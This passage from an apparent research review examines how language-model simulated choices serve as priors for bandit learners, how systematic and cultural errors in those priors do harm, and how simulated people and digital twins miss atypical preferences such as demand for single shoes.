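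When there are only two options, random replacement and flipping are statistically the same if they change the same number of answers, so the experiment doesn't show that random replacement is safer. Random replacement appeared much milder and never left the learner clearly worse off than a cold start, but half of the random picks match the original answer. Replacing 70 percent of the choices therefore changes only about 35 percent of them, and the learner could also tolerate flipping 35 percent. Bayley and colleagues use flipping to represent systematic bias, but they choose which answers to flip at random, so no single preference is affected more than another.

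### Errors that nobody injected

The runs without added corruption give better evidence about systematic error. The figures are again percentages of regret saved, with 10,000 simulated choices and 95 percent margins.

| Model | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 ± 1.0 | −1.4 ± 2.9 | 0.8 ± 0.9 |
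| Qwen 3 8B | 7.1 ± 1.2 | 0.2 ± 2.1 | −2.5 ± 2.6 |

On immigration, no model produced a measurable saving. On travel, Qwen's simulated choices made the learner worse than a cold start, though the margin for that result just includes zero. The losses with 1,000 and 3,000 simulated choices (1.4 and 2.4 percent) exceed their margins. The thresholds of 30, 40 and 50 percent therefore describe the vaccine survey better than the other two. On travel, flipping 30 percent of GPT-3.5's choices caused a loss, while flipping 50 percent of GPT-4o's still left a saving of about 1 percent.

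The travel prompt may partly explain Qwen's result. It begins with a statement that some states have recently passed policies that weaken democratic principles, which could make simulated holidaymakers give politics more weight than real ones do. The researchers tested only one wording, and GPT-4o did well with it.

Qwen's loss is much smaller than the 32 percent loss from flipping most of GPT-4o's vaccine answers, but no one would deploy a model with its answers flipped. Systematic errors do more harm than the same number of scattered errors, as in the course-allocation example. When errors are scattered, most answers about each attribute are still right, but errors that all concern one attribute, such as a state's politics, can reverse that attribute's weight.

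### How many real answers it takes to overrule the guess

Suppose a shop has room for one offer, either a pair of socks, which 10 percent of customers buy, or a single left shoe at the same profit. A language model simulates m customers, and 2 percent of them take the shoe. In fact 30 percent of this shop's customers would, because it stands next to a clinic that fits artificial legs. If each simulated customer counts as much as a real one, the learner's estimate after n real offers is on average

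(0.02m + 0.30n) / (m + n).

This exceeds 10 percent once n is greater than 0.4m.

| Simulated customers | Weight of the guess after 40 real offers | Real offers needed before the shoe beats the socks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4 |
| 40 | 50% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 4,000 |

The guess is the same in every row. A designer can also weaken it by counting each simulated customer as, say, a tenth of a real one, so that 10,000 simulated customers count as much as 1,000 real ones.

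Only offers of the single shoe count towards n, not sales of complete pairs, and a learner that predicts the socks will do better than the shoe tends not to offer the shoe. LinUCB's bonus for unfamiliar options is meant to prevent this, but it shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, including simulated ones, so 10,000 simulated customers reduce it to about a hundredth of its original size. A guess that is too low can therefore last, whereas customers' refusals tend to correct one that is too high.

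The survey experiments understate this problem because the learner finds out the right answer even when it guesses wrong. If a person has chosen one of two vaccines and the learner picks the other, the learner can tell which one was right. A shop gets less feedback, because selling a customer socks doesn't show whether she would have bought shoes if the shop had offered them.

Even a guess of moderate strength can outweigh the real data in a live system. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of the Korean platform Naver Webtoon that recommends comics by showing readers' comments about them. GPT-4.1 guesses how appealing each comment is, and the system counts that guess as 40 showings. The median comment had 12 real showings in a week, so the guess has 40/52 of the weight, or 77 percent. The system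 also discards clicks after seven days but keeps the guess at full strength, so the guess keeps that 77 percent share for as long as a comment gets 12 showings a week.

### The condition for a net benefit

Bayley and colleagues combine the error in a prior and the confidence behind it into one number:

B₀ = ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ measured on the scale of A₀.

Here θ₀ is the set of starting weights, θ* is the set of weights that describes real people, and A₀ records how much simulated evidence the learner has about each attribute. For a single attribute of standard size, this is roughly

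B₀ ≈ √m × |starting weight − true weight|.

A cold learner starts at zero with almost no confidence, so its B₀ is the size of the true weight. The researchers prove an upper limit on the learner's error that depends directly on B₀, and they use it to derive a limit on regret. Their condition for a benefit is that the simulated data makes B₀ smaller.

Chance variation in the starting weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and the formula multiplies it by √m, so its contribution to B₀ stays about the same however many choices the language model simulates. A systematic error doesn't shrink, so its contribution grows with the number of choices. If the starting weight is off by 0.1, B₀ is 1 with 100 simulated choices and 10 with 10,000. Randomly flipped answers also cause an error that doesn't shrink, because they make every preference look weaker than it is, but they don't reverse any preference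 unless more than half the answers are flipped.

The condition is strict. With one attribute and 10,000 simulated choices, the starting weight would have to be within 1 percent of the true one. The requirement is looser with many attributes, because the simulated evidence is spread more thinly, but a prior can clearly fail the condition and still help. The condition also compares upper limits on regret, and actual regret may be far below either limit.

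### Deciding whether to use the prior

The most direct check is to measure B₀, which Bayley and colleagues calculated as the distance between weights fitted to the simulated choices and weights fitted to the real ones. In all three surveys, the ranking of the four models by this distance matched their ranking by regret saved. But the researchers did not calculate B₀ for the cold learner, so the results don't show at what distance benefit turns into harm. The distances also can't be compared across surveys. Qwen's was 28.9 on travel, where it did harm, while GPT-4o's was 44.4 on vaccines, where it produced the largest saving of all.

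This check also needs real choices on the same task, which a system at a cold start doesn't have. The researchers used whole surveys and suggest a lighter test as future work. A small pilot might be enough. If twenty people answered five questions each, a model that agreed with 60 of their 100 choices would be two standard errors above chance. But the language-model priors that Arcanjo and colleagues tested were only as useful as data from about 6 to 40 surveyed people, so the pilot's answers might be as useful as the prior they were meant to check.

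The result of a check can also become outdated when the model changes. With 1,000 simulated choices, the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo available in early 2025 reduced regret by 17.6 percent on vaccines and 13.0 percent on immigration. The version available that autumn reduced it by 7.2 and 0.9 percent, respectively.

A business with enough traffic can compare users who get the prior with users who don't. Lee and colleagues did this for four weeks in March and April 2026, with about 595,000 users in each of three groups. One group got a prior that estimated a comment's appeal to each gender, another got a prior that favoured comments conveying what was distinctive about a comic, and the third got an uninformed prior. Compared with the uninformed prior, the distinctiveness prior lowered the click rate by 5.7 percent, while the gender prior raised it by 1.5 percent, which could be chance. Comments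 with higher gender scores also had higher click rates, but the distinctiveness scores showed no clear relation to clicks. The researchers checked this using clicks from the uninformed group, because a learner that starts with a prior shows high-scoring comments more often, which distorts its record. The distinctiveness prior may still have helped in another way, since users who clicked were slightly more likely to go on to read the comic, though that difference was not quite significant.

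Ordinary feedback is enough for a running check. In the method of Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, GPT-4o-mini predicts the response to the chosen option before the learner sees it. It also predicts responses to the options not chosen, and the learner counts those as fractions of real observations. The fraction is

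0.3 × exp(−10E),

where E is a running average of the squared error in the predictions that the learner could check.

The check did not help in their test on news recommendations. Over 100 rounds, regret was 32 with no language model, 26 when predictions had a fixed weight of 0.1, and 33 with the check. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may not be reliable, but there are two reasons to expect the check to work poorly here. E starts at zero, so the predictions have their greatest weight before any of them has been tested. Clicks were also rare. About 38 percent of rounds included an article the user had clicked among the five candidates, so an average article had a 7.6 percent chance of a click. A model that predicted no click for every article would have an E of about 0.076 and keep a weight of 0.14, even though it would not help choose between articles.

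The wording of the question mattered more than the check. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini what reward an option would have produced, instead of how likely the user was to click an article, regret rose to 35.

Limiting the prior's strength requires no data. *ParetoBandit* (2026), a paper on routing requests among language models, compares a prior worth about 10 observations with one worth about 1,164. The learner overrides the weak prior within tens of observations, which limits both the damage from a bad guess and the benefit from a good one. Asking the language model how strong the prior should be is unlikely to work, since Qwen's ranges in the Swissmetro survey were about sixteen times too narrow. The influence of the auction proxy's guesses declined on a fixed schedule, which also needs no data and limits how long a wrong guess can do harm.

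A fading guess has one more advantage over the running check, which tests predictions only for options the learner has tried. If the prior keeps a shop from ever offering a single shoe, the error in that guess never enters E. If the predictions about socks are excellent, the check would increase their weight and also the weight of the wrong guess about the shoe.

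## Pairings and preferences that differ between cultures

People in some countries have written far more of a language model's training text than people in others, which could make the model's errors all go in the same direction. Errors do the most harm when this happens. If its assumptions about a normal meal or a suitable present come mostly from the United States, it will make the same mistake about nearly everyone in a country with different customs.

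### Rice, forks and gifts of nine

*FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) contrasts eating a salad with a fork rather than a chainsaw, which is common sense, with eating a bowl of rice, which some people do with a fork and others with chopsticks, depending on their culture. It contains 184 questions about food customs. Some name a country, some only hint at one and some leave it open. One question, which *CookingSense* (2024) quotes, begins with a man ordering sweet and sour pork at a restaurant. The dish hints at a cuisine, but the restaurant could be anywhere. *FORK* tested only models from the BERT family of early language models and found that their assumptions fitted US culture better than others.

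For someone who eats rice with chopsticks, rice and chopsticks are complements, while a fork adds little to the meal. A fork and chopsticks are substitutes, since nobody needs both. A language model could therefore correctly predict that a person needs a utensil for rice but choose the wrong one.

Suppose a program packs takeaway meals and asks a language model how likely a customer is to want a fork with her rice. If the prompt doesn't say where she lives, the answer will be something like an average over places:

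P(fork) = w₁ × P(fork | place 1) + w₂ × P(fork | place 2) + …

A model's answer can be treated as an average of preferences across places, where each place has a weight w. If 80 percent of the weight goes to places where 90 percent of people want a fork, and 20 percent to places where 5 percent do, the answer is 73 percent, which is far too high for a customer in the second kind of place. Language models don't literally do this calculation, but it separates two sources of error. The model can give too much weight to the wrong place, or its estimate for a place can be wrong.

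*NormAd* (2024) tested whether language models, including GPT-4, could judge if someone's behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The models did worse on gift-giving than on eating, visiting or basic etiquette. Gift-giving norms cover details such as the number, colour and presentation of gifts. The models also tended to answer that behaviour was acceptable, so a model choosing a gift to buy could miss that it is inappropriate.

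Lucky and unlucky numbers differ even between neighbouring countries. According to *CultureSynth* (2025), a paper on generating test questions about culture, nine is unlucky in Japan because it sounds like a word for suffering, but in China it stands for long life. One of the paper's sample questions asks for a few lucky numbers without naming a country, so the right answer depends on who is asking.

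If these beliefs carry over to a box of cakes, they create an odd preference structure. Imagine a Japanese customer who would pay $16 for a gift box of eight, $10 for nine and $20 for ten. A ninth cake lowers the value by $6, but a ninth and a tenth together raise it by $4, so those two cakes are strong complements. For a Chinese customer the box of nine might be the best of the three. The XOR bids in the auction experiment could not represent the Japanese customer, because they assume that an extra item never makes a bundle worse. (She could of course eat one cake before wrapping the box.)

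Some presents are inappropriate in any quantity. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that stops before buying a clock, because the Chinese phrase for giving someone a clock suggests sending them off to their death. The clock's value depends on its purpose, not on what else the recipient has, so this isn't an example of preference structure. A program that buys presents still needs to account for it.

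### What models know about daily life in different places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind of knowledge. For each of 16 countries and regions, it has 500 questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, such as what snack preschool children usually eat. About five local people answered each question, and a model's short answer counts as right if it matches any of theirs.

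When questioned in each place's local language, the models in the test correctly answered an average of 79.2 percent of questions about the United States, 69.1 percent about Spain, 50.8 percent about Iran, 21.2 percent about northern Nigeria and 12.2 percent about Ethiopia. Scores were lower on food and holidays than on work and education, which is unfortunate because meals and celebrations involve many things that people want together.

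Myung and colleagues also had people sort some of GPT-4's wrong answers. Nearly half of those about Ethiopia were stereotypes. For West Java, GPT-4 often answered food questions with seblak, one of the region's most famous dishes, whatever the question was. Most of its answers about North Korea described South Korea. In the formula, the Korean errors come from giving weight to the wrong place, and the seblak errors come from a stereotyped picture of the right place.

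These are old models. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 combinations of language and place in a public competition. On the newly added combinations, GPT-4.1 with a plain instruction averaged 59.5 percent on short answers. The top-ranked team got the same average with GPT-5.2 and a search through documents about each region. Teams reached perfect or nearly perfect scores on some of the older sets, but the organisers suspect that newer models had trained on the published answers, so scores on the new sets are more reliable.

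Scores were much higher when the models could choose from a list. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 percent on multiple-choice questions, where chance is 25 percent. Part of the gap arises because short answers have to match the wording of the key. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, the checkers rated them 18 points higher than the automatic scorer did. The rest of the gap suggests that a model can often recognise a local custom that it wouldn't have come up with. A system should therefore get more out of a language model by listing possible pairings and asking which ones fit than by asking an open question, as long as the list includes the right pairing.

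*Global PIQA* (2025) covers 141 language varieties and had more than 350 contributors from over 65 countries. One part consists of questions that native speakers wrote about everyday life, over half of which involve local food, customs or similar topics. The other part consists of 103 questions that avoid local references as far as possible, translated into 131 varieties. In the latest version, which includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, some commercial models average over 90 percent on both parts.

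Scores vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the test, got 88.1 percent on the translated questions in European languages but 60.5 percent in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Some of that gap comes from trouble with the languages themselves. In Lingala, however, the best model got 92 percent on the translated questions but only 72 percent on the local ones. Guessing would score 25 percent on the translated questions, which have four options, and 50 percent on the local ones, which have two. The model therefore got 89 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score on the translated questions, but only 44 percent of the way on the local ones. It evidently understood Lingala but lacked the local knowledge, although the local questions may also be harder, and there are only 100 of them.

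*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 587 dishes, using photographs, ingredients and cooking steps. Leading models scored 94 to 97 percent on the standard four-option questions, but at most 56 percent when they had to choose which of four Chinese regional cuisines a dish belonged to. They recognised 78 percent of Sichuan dishes and 19 percent of Anhui dishes. The models scored 7 to 18 percentage points higher when given a dish's name than when given its picture, so a shopping program that reads product names would probably be more accurate than a cooking robot that relies on a camera.

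All the dishes, including the Italian and Thai ones, came from one Chinese recipe site. Zeng and colleagues chose this to include dishes that cooks have adapted from abroad, but it means a model could be right about how Italians cook and still get a question wrong. During their checks, they had to remove "Mexican bread", which is a Chinese bakery product.

These tests measure whether a model can identify what people usually do. They don't measure how much anyone would pay, and apart from the utensil questions, they test little about which items people need together. A model that can name the usual snack in Addis Ababa may not be able to name what people there would want to drink with it.

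### The same car survey in the United States and China

The choice surveys in Arcanjo and colleagues' study allow one direct comparison of a language-model prior in two countries. In 2012 and 2013, researchers asked new-car buyers in the United States and three Chinese cities the same questions. Each person chose 15 times among three imaginary cars that differed in price, engine, running cost, acceleration and the brand's country of origin. The language-model prior came from Qwen3-32B's estimates of what each buyer would pay for these attributes.

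| Before any choices | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, uninformed prior | 33.6% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy, language model told about the person | 52.3% | 43.6% |
| Accuracy, survey-based prior | 64.1% | 50.1% |
| Log-loss, uninformed prior | 1.101 | 1.100 |
| Log-loss, language model told about the person | 0.989 | 1.150 |
| Log-loss, language model told only the task | 0.962 | 1.077 |
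| Log-loss, survey-based prior | 0.789 | 0.987 |

The language model raised accuracy by 18.7 points in the United States and 7.3 points in China, and both gains were statistically significant. The larger gain in the United States suggests that the model has better information about Americans' preferences. Log-loss (lower is better) improved in the United States but got nominally worse in China.

Much of the difference in accuracy arises because the Chinese buyers' choices were harder to predict by any method. A prior fitted to the answers of 348 other Chinese buyers predicted only half of these choices correctly. After 12 observed choices per person, a survey-based prior reached 72.8 percent accuracy for Americans and 55.3 percent for Chinese buyers. If the survey-based figures in the table show the best accuracy achievable at the start, the language model achieved 61 percent of the possible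 gain in the United States and 53 percent in China, a small difference for samples of 100 people each.

The log-loss figures are harder to explain away. In the United States, the language model achieved 36 percent of the possible improvement with personal details and 45 percent without them. In China, it achieved none with them and about 20 percent without. But the rise in China's log loss from 1.100 to 1.150 when personal details were added was far from significant. Even the survey-based prior's lead of 0.16 over the language model was not significant in China, although a smaller lead of 0.11 over the uninformed prior was significant in the United States. The Chinese scores must therefore vary much more from person to person, as they would if the prior were confidently wrong about some buyers and reasonable about others.

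The age of the surveys is another problem. The prompt for a different survey, on electric cars, specifies the year as 2019, but the prompts for these two include no date. Qwen may have described more recent buyers, whose opinions of electric cars and Chinese brands probably differ from those of buyers in 2012. That could affect the estimates for both countries, and the error may well be larger for China, where both markets have changed so much.

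The prompts for both countries were in English. The Chinese version used yuan and kilometres and named the country and the buyer's city, which is one of the usual remedies, but the log-loss was still poor. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so an American model's lack of knowledge about China can't explain the result. Arcanjo and colleagues tested seven other models only on other surveys, including the American car survey, so it isn't known how they would have compared with Qwen on the Chinese one.

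The prior could replace about the same number of surveyed people in each country. The comparison is only weak evidence of a cultural bias. A better test would use recent surveys, prompts in both languages and models from both countries. It would also need to ask about items that people want together.

### Naming the country

Telling the model where the person lives should correct a prior that describes the wrong place. In the formula, this moves the weight to one country. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that this works, because the wrong options are answers from other countries and the same English question often appears for several places with different options. A model that ignored the country's name would do badly, but GPT-4.1 answered 84.9 percent of the questions correctly for Morocco and 99.2 percent for Ecuador.

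Naming a country cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. GPT-4.1 scored 43.4 percent on short English questions that named Morocco. In *NormAd*, adding the country and either a value or a rule of thumb to the prompt made gifts less difficult for some models but not all.

The name may also prompt stereotyped answers, as the seblak answers suggest. One team in the 2026 competition reported stereotypes about Japan among its system's errors. Another team told its models to prefer widespread everyday behaviour to stereotypes and ceremonial customs. It averaged 93.1 percent on multiple choice, barely above GPT-4.1's 92.7, and it used different models, so the instruction may not explain the difference.

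Looking up local information is a stronger version of the same remedy. One team found that this helped with less well-covered places, such as Japan and Ethiopia, but sometimes hurt with the United Kingdom and the United States. Presumably, the model can rely on the documents at the expense of what it already knew. This suggests that a shop should add local documents only where the model does badly without them.

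Customs can also differ within a country. *Common to Whom?* asked people from five regions of India 515 questions about everyday life, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4 percent of them. Eight models got between 13.4 and 20.9 percent right on region-specific questions, and they chose answers from central and northern India too often. A prompt that specifies only "a customer in India" would therefore still produce answers that average over many regional differences.

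### Asking in the local language

People in Japan mostly write about their daily lives in Japanese, so a model might draw on better sources when asked in Japanese. The results of Ousidhoum and colleagues can help test this, because GPT-4.1 answered questions about the same places in both languages.

| Place | Local language | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English |
|---|---|---|---|
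| Japan | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ecuador | Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |

Of the 14 places with scores in both English and at least one other language, the other language did better in eight and English did better in six, including Singapore, where English is a local language. Myung and colleagues had found the same split two years earlier. The local language helped where the models had plenty of text in it, as with Spanish and Chinese. English did better where they had much less, as with Amharic and Azerbaijani, so using the local language works worst for many of the people who most need the improvement.

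Ecuador doesn't fit this rule, since Spanish text is plentiful. But the top-ranked team scored 69.8 percent in Spanish and 58.6 percent in English, so the reversal seems peculiar to GPT-4.1. Ireland probably doesn't fit because people have written far more about Irish life in English than in Irish. Strict matching may also explain some of the losses, because it counts a right answer as wrong if the spelling or word form is unexpected.

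The language of a question can also bias a model towards the wrong country. In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues asked models in Russian and Ukrainian where dishes from the former Soviet states came from. The models too often named countries associated with the language of the question. Lavrouk and colleagues traced the errors partly to misleading combinations of dishes and places in the training text. A shop that serves Russian speakers in several countries would need to name the country in its question, and the language might still bias the answer towards Russia.

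No published comparison here covers the estimates that a shop or an auction program would use. A model could answer questions about Japanese breakfasts more accurately in Japanese and still be no better at estimating what a breakfast is worth to someone. This would be easy to test with the Chinese car survey, since the prompts only need translating.

### Models trained locally

A model trained on more text from a region should answer questions about that region more accurately, and there was some evidence of this in 2024. Among the models that Myung and colleagues tested, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B had the highest score for China. HyperCLOVA-X, from the Korean company Naver, did about as well as GPT-4 on South Korea and better on North Korea.

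The newer results are less encouraging. GPT-4.1 scored 63.4 percent on questions in Taiwanese Mandarin and 80.8 percent on those in Singaporean Mandarin, compared with 57.0 and 73.8 percent for the Qwen model that the organisers of the 2026 competition used for comparison. Qwen's advantage should be greatest on questions about mainland China, but models may have seen those questions, among others, in training.

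One team combined a general model with one for the continent and one for the country or a similar culture, and had them revise each other's answers. The combined system averaged 55.1 percent, below GPT-4.1's 59.5, but it beat GPT-4.1 in five languages or dialects, including Irish (54.8 to 41.0 percent) and Moroccan Arabic (36.4 to 31.2). For both Ireland and Morocco, however, GPT-4.1 scored higher still when the questions were in English, and asking one model in English is much simpler than having three models debate.

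A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whose outlook it will reflect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models' answers to two questionnaires on values with people's answers. The Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, but according to the paper's subtitle, US values persist in them. Values differ from preferences about foods such as rice and cakes, but the likely reason, that developers everywhere train on much of the same text, would apply to both.

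A model's knowledge of a custom depends on whether its training text includes that custom. Even a local model could miss a pairing that people in the region never write down.

### Purchase records have a home country too

A defender of language models could reply that purchase records are no more neutral. The product-pairing systems in this field learned mostly from customers of Amazon and one Japanese supplier. A program trained on American grocery baskets would be as likely as any language model to pair rice with a fork, and it could not adjust if told that the customer lived in Osaka.

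The reply is fair when the records come from somewhere else. But a shop knows where its records come from and can collect more in the right place, whereas nobody can say exactly whose habits a language model has averaged. In the Chinese car survey, answers from about six local buyers were enough to match Qwen's estimates on both measures.

Nobody seems to have tested the case the reply depends on, in which a company enters a new country with records only from its old one. The two car surveys asked the same questions, so they could be used for this test. One could predict the Chinese choices from a prior fitted to American buyers and compare those predictions with Qwen's. If the American prior did worse, a language model would be the better choice for the company's first customers abroad, at least until the company had surveyed a few of them.

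Local records lose much of their advantage when the question is which items belong together. If every gift box in a Japanese shop holds eight or ten cakes, the shop's sales records contain no evidence about boxes of nine. Although the records come from the right country, they cannot be used to correct a language model that suggests nine because the number is lucky in China.

Someone who lives there could correct it at once. Myung and colleagues needed only about five people per place to write the answer key for *BLEnD*, and a shop could ask the same number of its customers about cakes or rice. It should not expect them all to agree, because on average about three in five people gave the most popular answer to a *BLEnD* question.

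## People whose preferences are not typical

Local customers can correct a wrong guess about a custom, but some people's preferences differ from the custom wherever they live. A left shoe without the right one is worth little to almost everyone, but not to someone who has only a left foot. Such a customer is atypical, meaning that their preference structure differs from the most common one in the population that a model describes.

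### Customers who want one shoe

Stef Reid, a retired Paralympic sprinter and long jumper, lost her right foot in a boat accident and runs on a carbon-fibre blade, so she needs only left running shoes. The BBC's *Why I want Nike, Adidas and Puma to sell single shoes* reports that good running shoes cost around £200 a pair and that she wasted hundreds of pounds on shoes she never wore. In 2024 she asked Nike whether she could buy one shoe at a reduced price. Fortune's *Paralympian criticizes Nike and Decathlon for refusing to sell single shoes* (2024) reports that Nike refused, although its shops were displaying mannequins with a running blade and a single shoe.

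Jack Pimblett, whom the BBC also interviewed, was born with a club foot. He wears a size 5 shoe on his right foot and a size 7 on his left, so he buys two pairs, for about £150 altogether, and can't use one shoe from each pair.

Some retailers cater for these customers. WGBH (2018) found single-shoe programmes at Nordstrom, Nike and Birkenstock, though most companies had none. In July 2020 the online retailer Zappos began selling single shoes and pairs with a different size for each foot, from six brands, according to News On 6 (2020). Nike later sold single shoes at half price in selected shops, but the BBC found that customers had to go through a support team and could not order online. Amplitude's *Adidas Joins Movement to Sell Single Shoes* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Adidas had a half-price single-shoe service in selected European shops.

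None of these customers would stand out in the records of a shop that sells only pairs. The dollar amounts are invented, on the same scale as those in the earlier shoe example.

| Customer | Left shoe alone | Right shoe alone | Pair in one size | What the shop records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | $0 | $0 | $80 | One pair |
| Runner who needs only a left shoe | $80 | $0 | $80 | One pair |
| Left foot size 7, right foot size 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Two pairs, in different sizes |

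For the runner, the two shoes are not complements. For the third customer, a left shoe in size 7 and a right shoe in size 5 are perfect complements, but the shop never sells them together, so he buys two pairs, which look like a purchase for two people.

Josh Sundquist, a comedian and athlete, spends less by trading shoes with a friend who is an amputee on the opposite side, as he explains in a post that Upworthy quotes. The first pair they shared came from Zappos in 2011. Zappos would have recorded one ordinary sale, although two people each wanted one shoe.

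### How many purchases overturn a confident guess

Suppose a shop does sell single shoes, and its system starts out nearly sure that a customer wants only pairs. With the same 5 percent error as in the calculations about choosing questions, each single-shoe purchase divides the odds of "pairs only" by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. After n purchases,

new odds = old odds / 19ⁿ.

A prior of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. One purchase reduces the odds to 5.2 to 1, a probability of 84 percent, and a second reduces them to 0.27 to 1, or 22 percent.

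| Prior probability of "pairs only" | After one single-shoe purchase | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 84% | 22% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 73% | 13% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 97% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High confidence delays the correction by only a few purchases. Each purchase divides the odds that the customer is typical by 19, so odds of a million to one fall below one to one after five purchases. The learner that trained on simulated customers needed far more evidence because it averaged real and simulated answers instead of comparing two explanations of one person. The factor of 19 assumes that mistakes are independent. If a misleading photograph causes a typical customer to order one shoe, it may do so again, and the second order should then be weaker evidence.

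No evidence can change a prior of 100 percent, because it gives the alternative a probability of zero, and 19 times zero is zero. A system can end up with such a prior by accident if it rounds 0.3 percent down to zero, or if its designer leaves a possibility off the list. Suppose the system considers only customers who want single shoes and customers who want ordinary pairs, and it offers Pimblett a lone left shoe. He refuses because he also needs a right shoe in a different size. The system counts his refusal as evidence that he wants ordinary pairs, and its confidence rises from 99 to 99.95 percent. The same would happen with Reid if the shop offered her a right shoe.

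### Evidence that appears only after an offer

As with the two shoe hypotheses, no purchase changes the odds if the shop sells only pairs. Reid has to pay for a shoe she can't wear, whatever prior the system starts with.

A confident prior also makes a system less likely to offer what people with unusual preferences want. In the example of the shop that could offer either socks or a single shoe, the system is 99.9 percent sure that a customer wants a pair of shoes. It expects about 5 percent of customers to accept a single shoe, nearly all of them by mistake. If the shop therefore doesn't offer single shoes, the absence of single-shoe sales seems to confirm the prior.

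In SouthGATV's *Zappos is now selling single shoes and mixed size pairs*, a manager explains that customers had been asking for both for years before the company sold them. Five months after the launch, Zappos reported that searches for "single shoes" had risen sharply, and it had expanded the range by 86 percent, according to Disability Scoop's *Zappos Doubles Shoe Program For People With Disabilities* (2020). The 86 percent doesn't measure sales, and publicity probably caused some of the searches. But people seldom search a shop for something they believe it doesn't sell, so a low number of searches before the launch would have been poor evidence of low demand.

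The evidence that existed before 2020 was in words, which a system that learns only from purchases cannot use. Customers had written to the company, and amputees and parents had formed groups to swap shoes.

### Simulated customers are too much alike

A company could survey simulated people to look for hidden demand without stocking anything, but only if the simulated people vary as much as real ones. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested this in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, using nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. They gave 11 language models the same tasks and instructions as the human participants.

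The models often reproduced the main effects. The largest Qwen model did so in seven of the nine experiments, under a stricter statistical standard than the human replications had used. The models were worse at reproducing the spread of answers. When people ordered stock of a high-profit product, their orders covered a wide range, while those of four strong models clustered around a few quantities. The researchers measured the gap between simulated and human answers by how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the human ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, a mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70 percent of the gap in four experiments. Prompting the model to reason first mostly changed its average answer rather than the spread.

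A survey of simulated customers can get the average nearly right and still miss rare customers. If one customer in 200 wants single shoes, a survey of 1,000 real customers would find about five. If 1,000 simulated customers all gave the typical answer, the survey would find none, but its estimate of the share who want pairs would be off by only half a percentage point.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, found the same lack of variety within groups. They compared 3,200 Americans, recruited across 16 identities, with four models from 2023 that answered as members of those groups. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, GPT-4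 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

### Models of particular people

A digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers new questions as that person would. In principle, a twin of Reid would ask for a left running shoe.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest direct test. They built digital twins of 1,784 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit, so an answer one step off on a seven-point scale scores 83 percent. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins.

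| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over knowing nothing about the person. They improved the correlation more, but it remained weak.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how much of such a score reflects the individual. In four public datasets, including that of Peng and colleagues, they subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. After this subtraction, the predictions accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variation in the answers. In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the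 language model.

Some of the variation in how people departed from the average is noise that nobody could predict. In one of the datasets, the same people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and about 61 percent of this variation was stable. Only a tenth of the stable part came from people who tend to give high or low answers to everything. The rest was specific to a person and a question, such as someone liking jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The language model recovered about 10 percent of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent.

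Wanting one running shoe is a departure of this kind, and a general description of Reid might not reveal it. Using more detailed descriptions and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, still did not capture most of these departures. The model also didn't use all the information available to it. A simple regression predicted individual differences about two to three times as well from the same records, although it had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the question.

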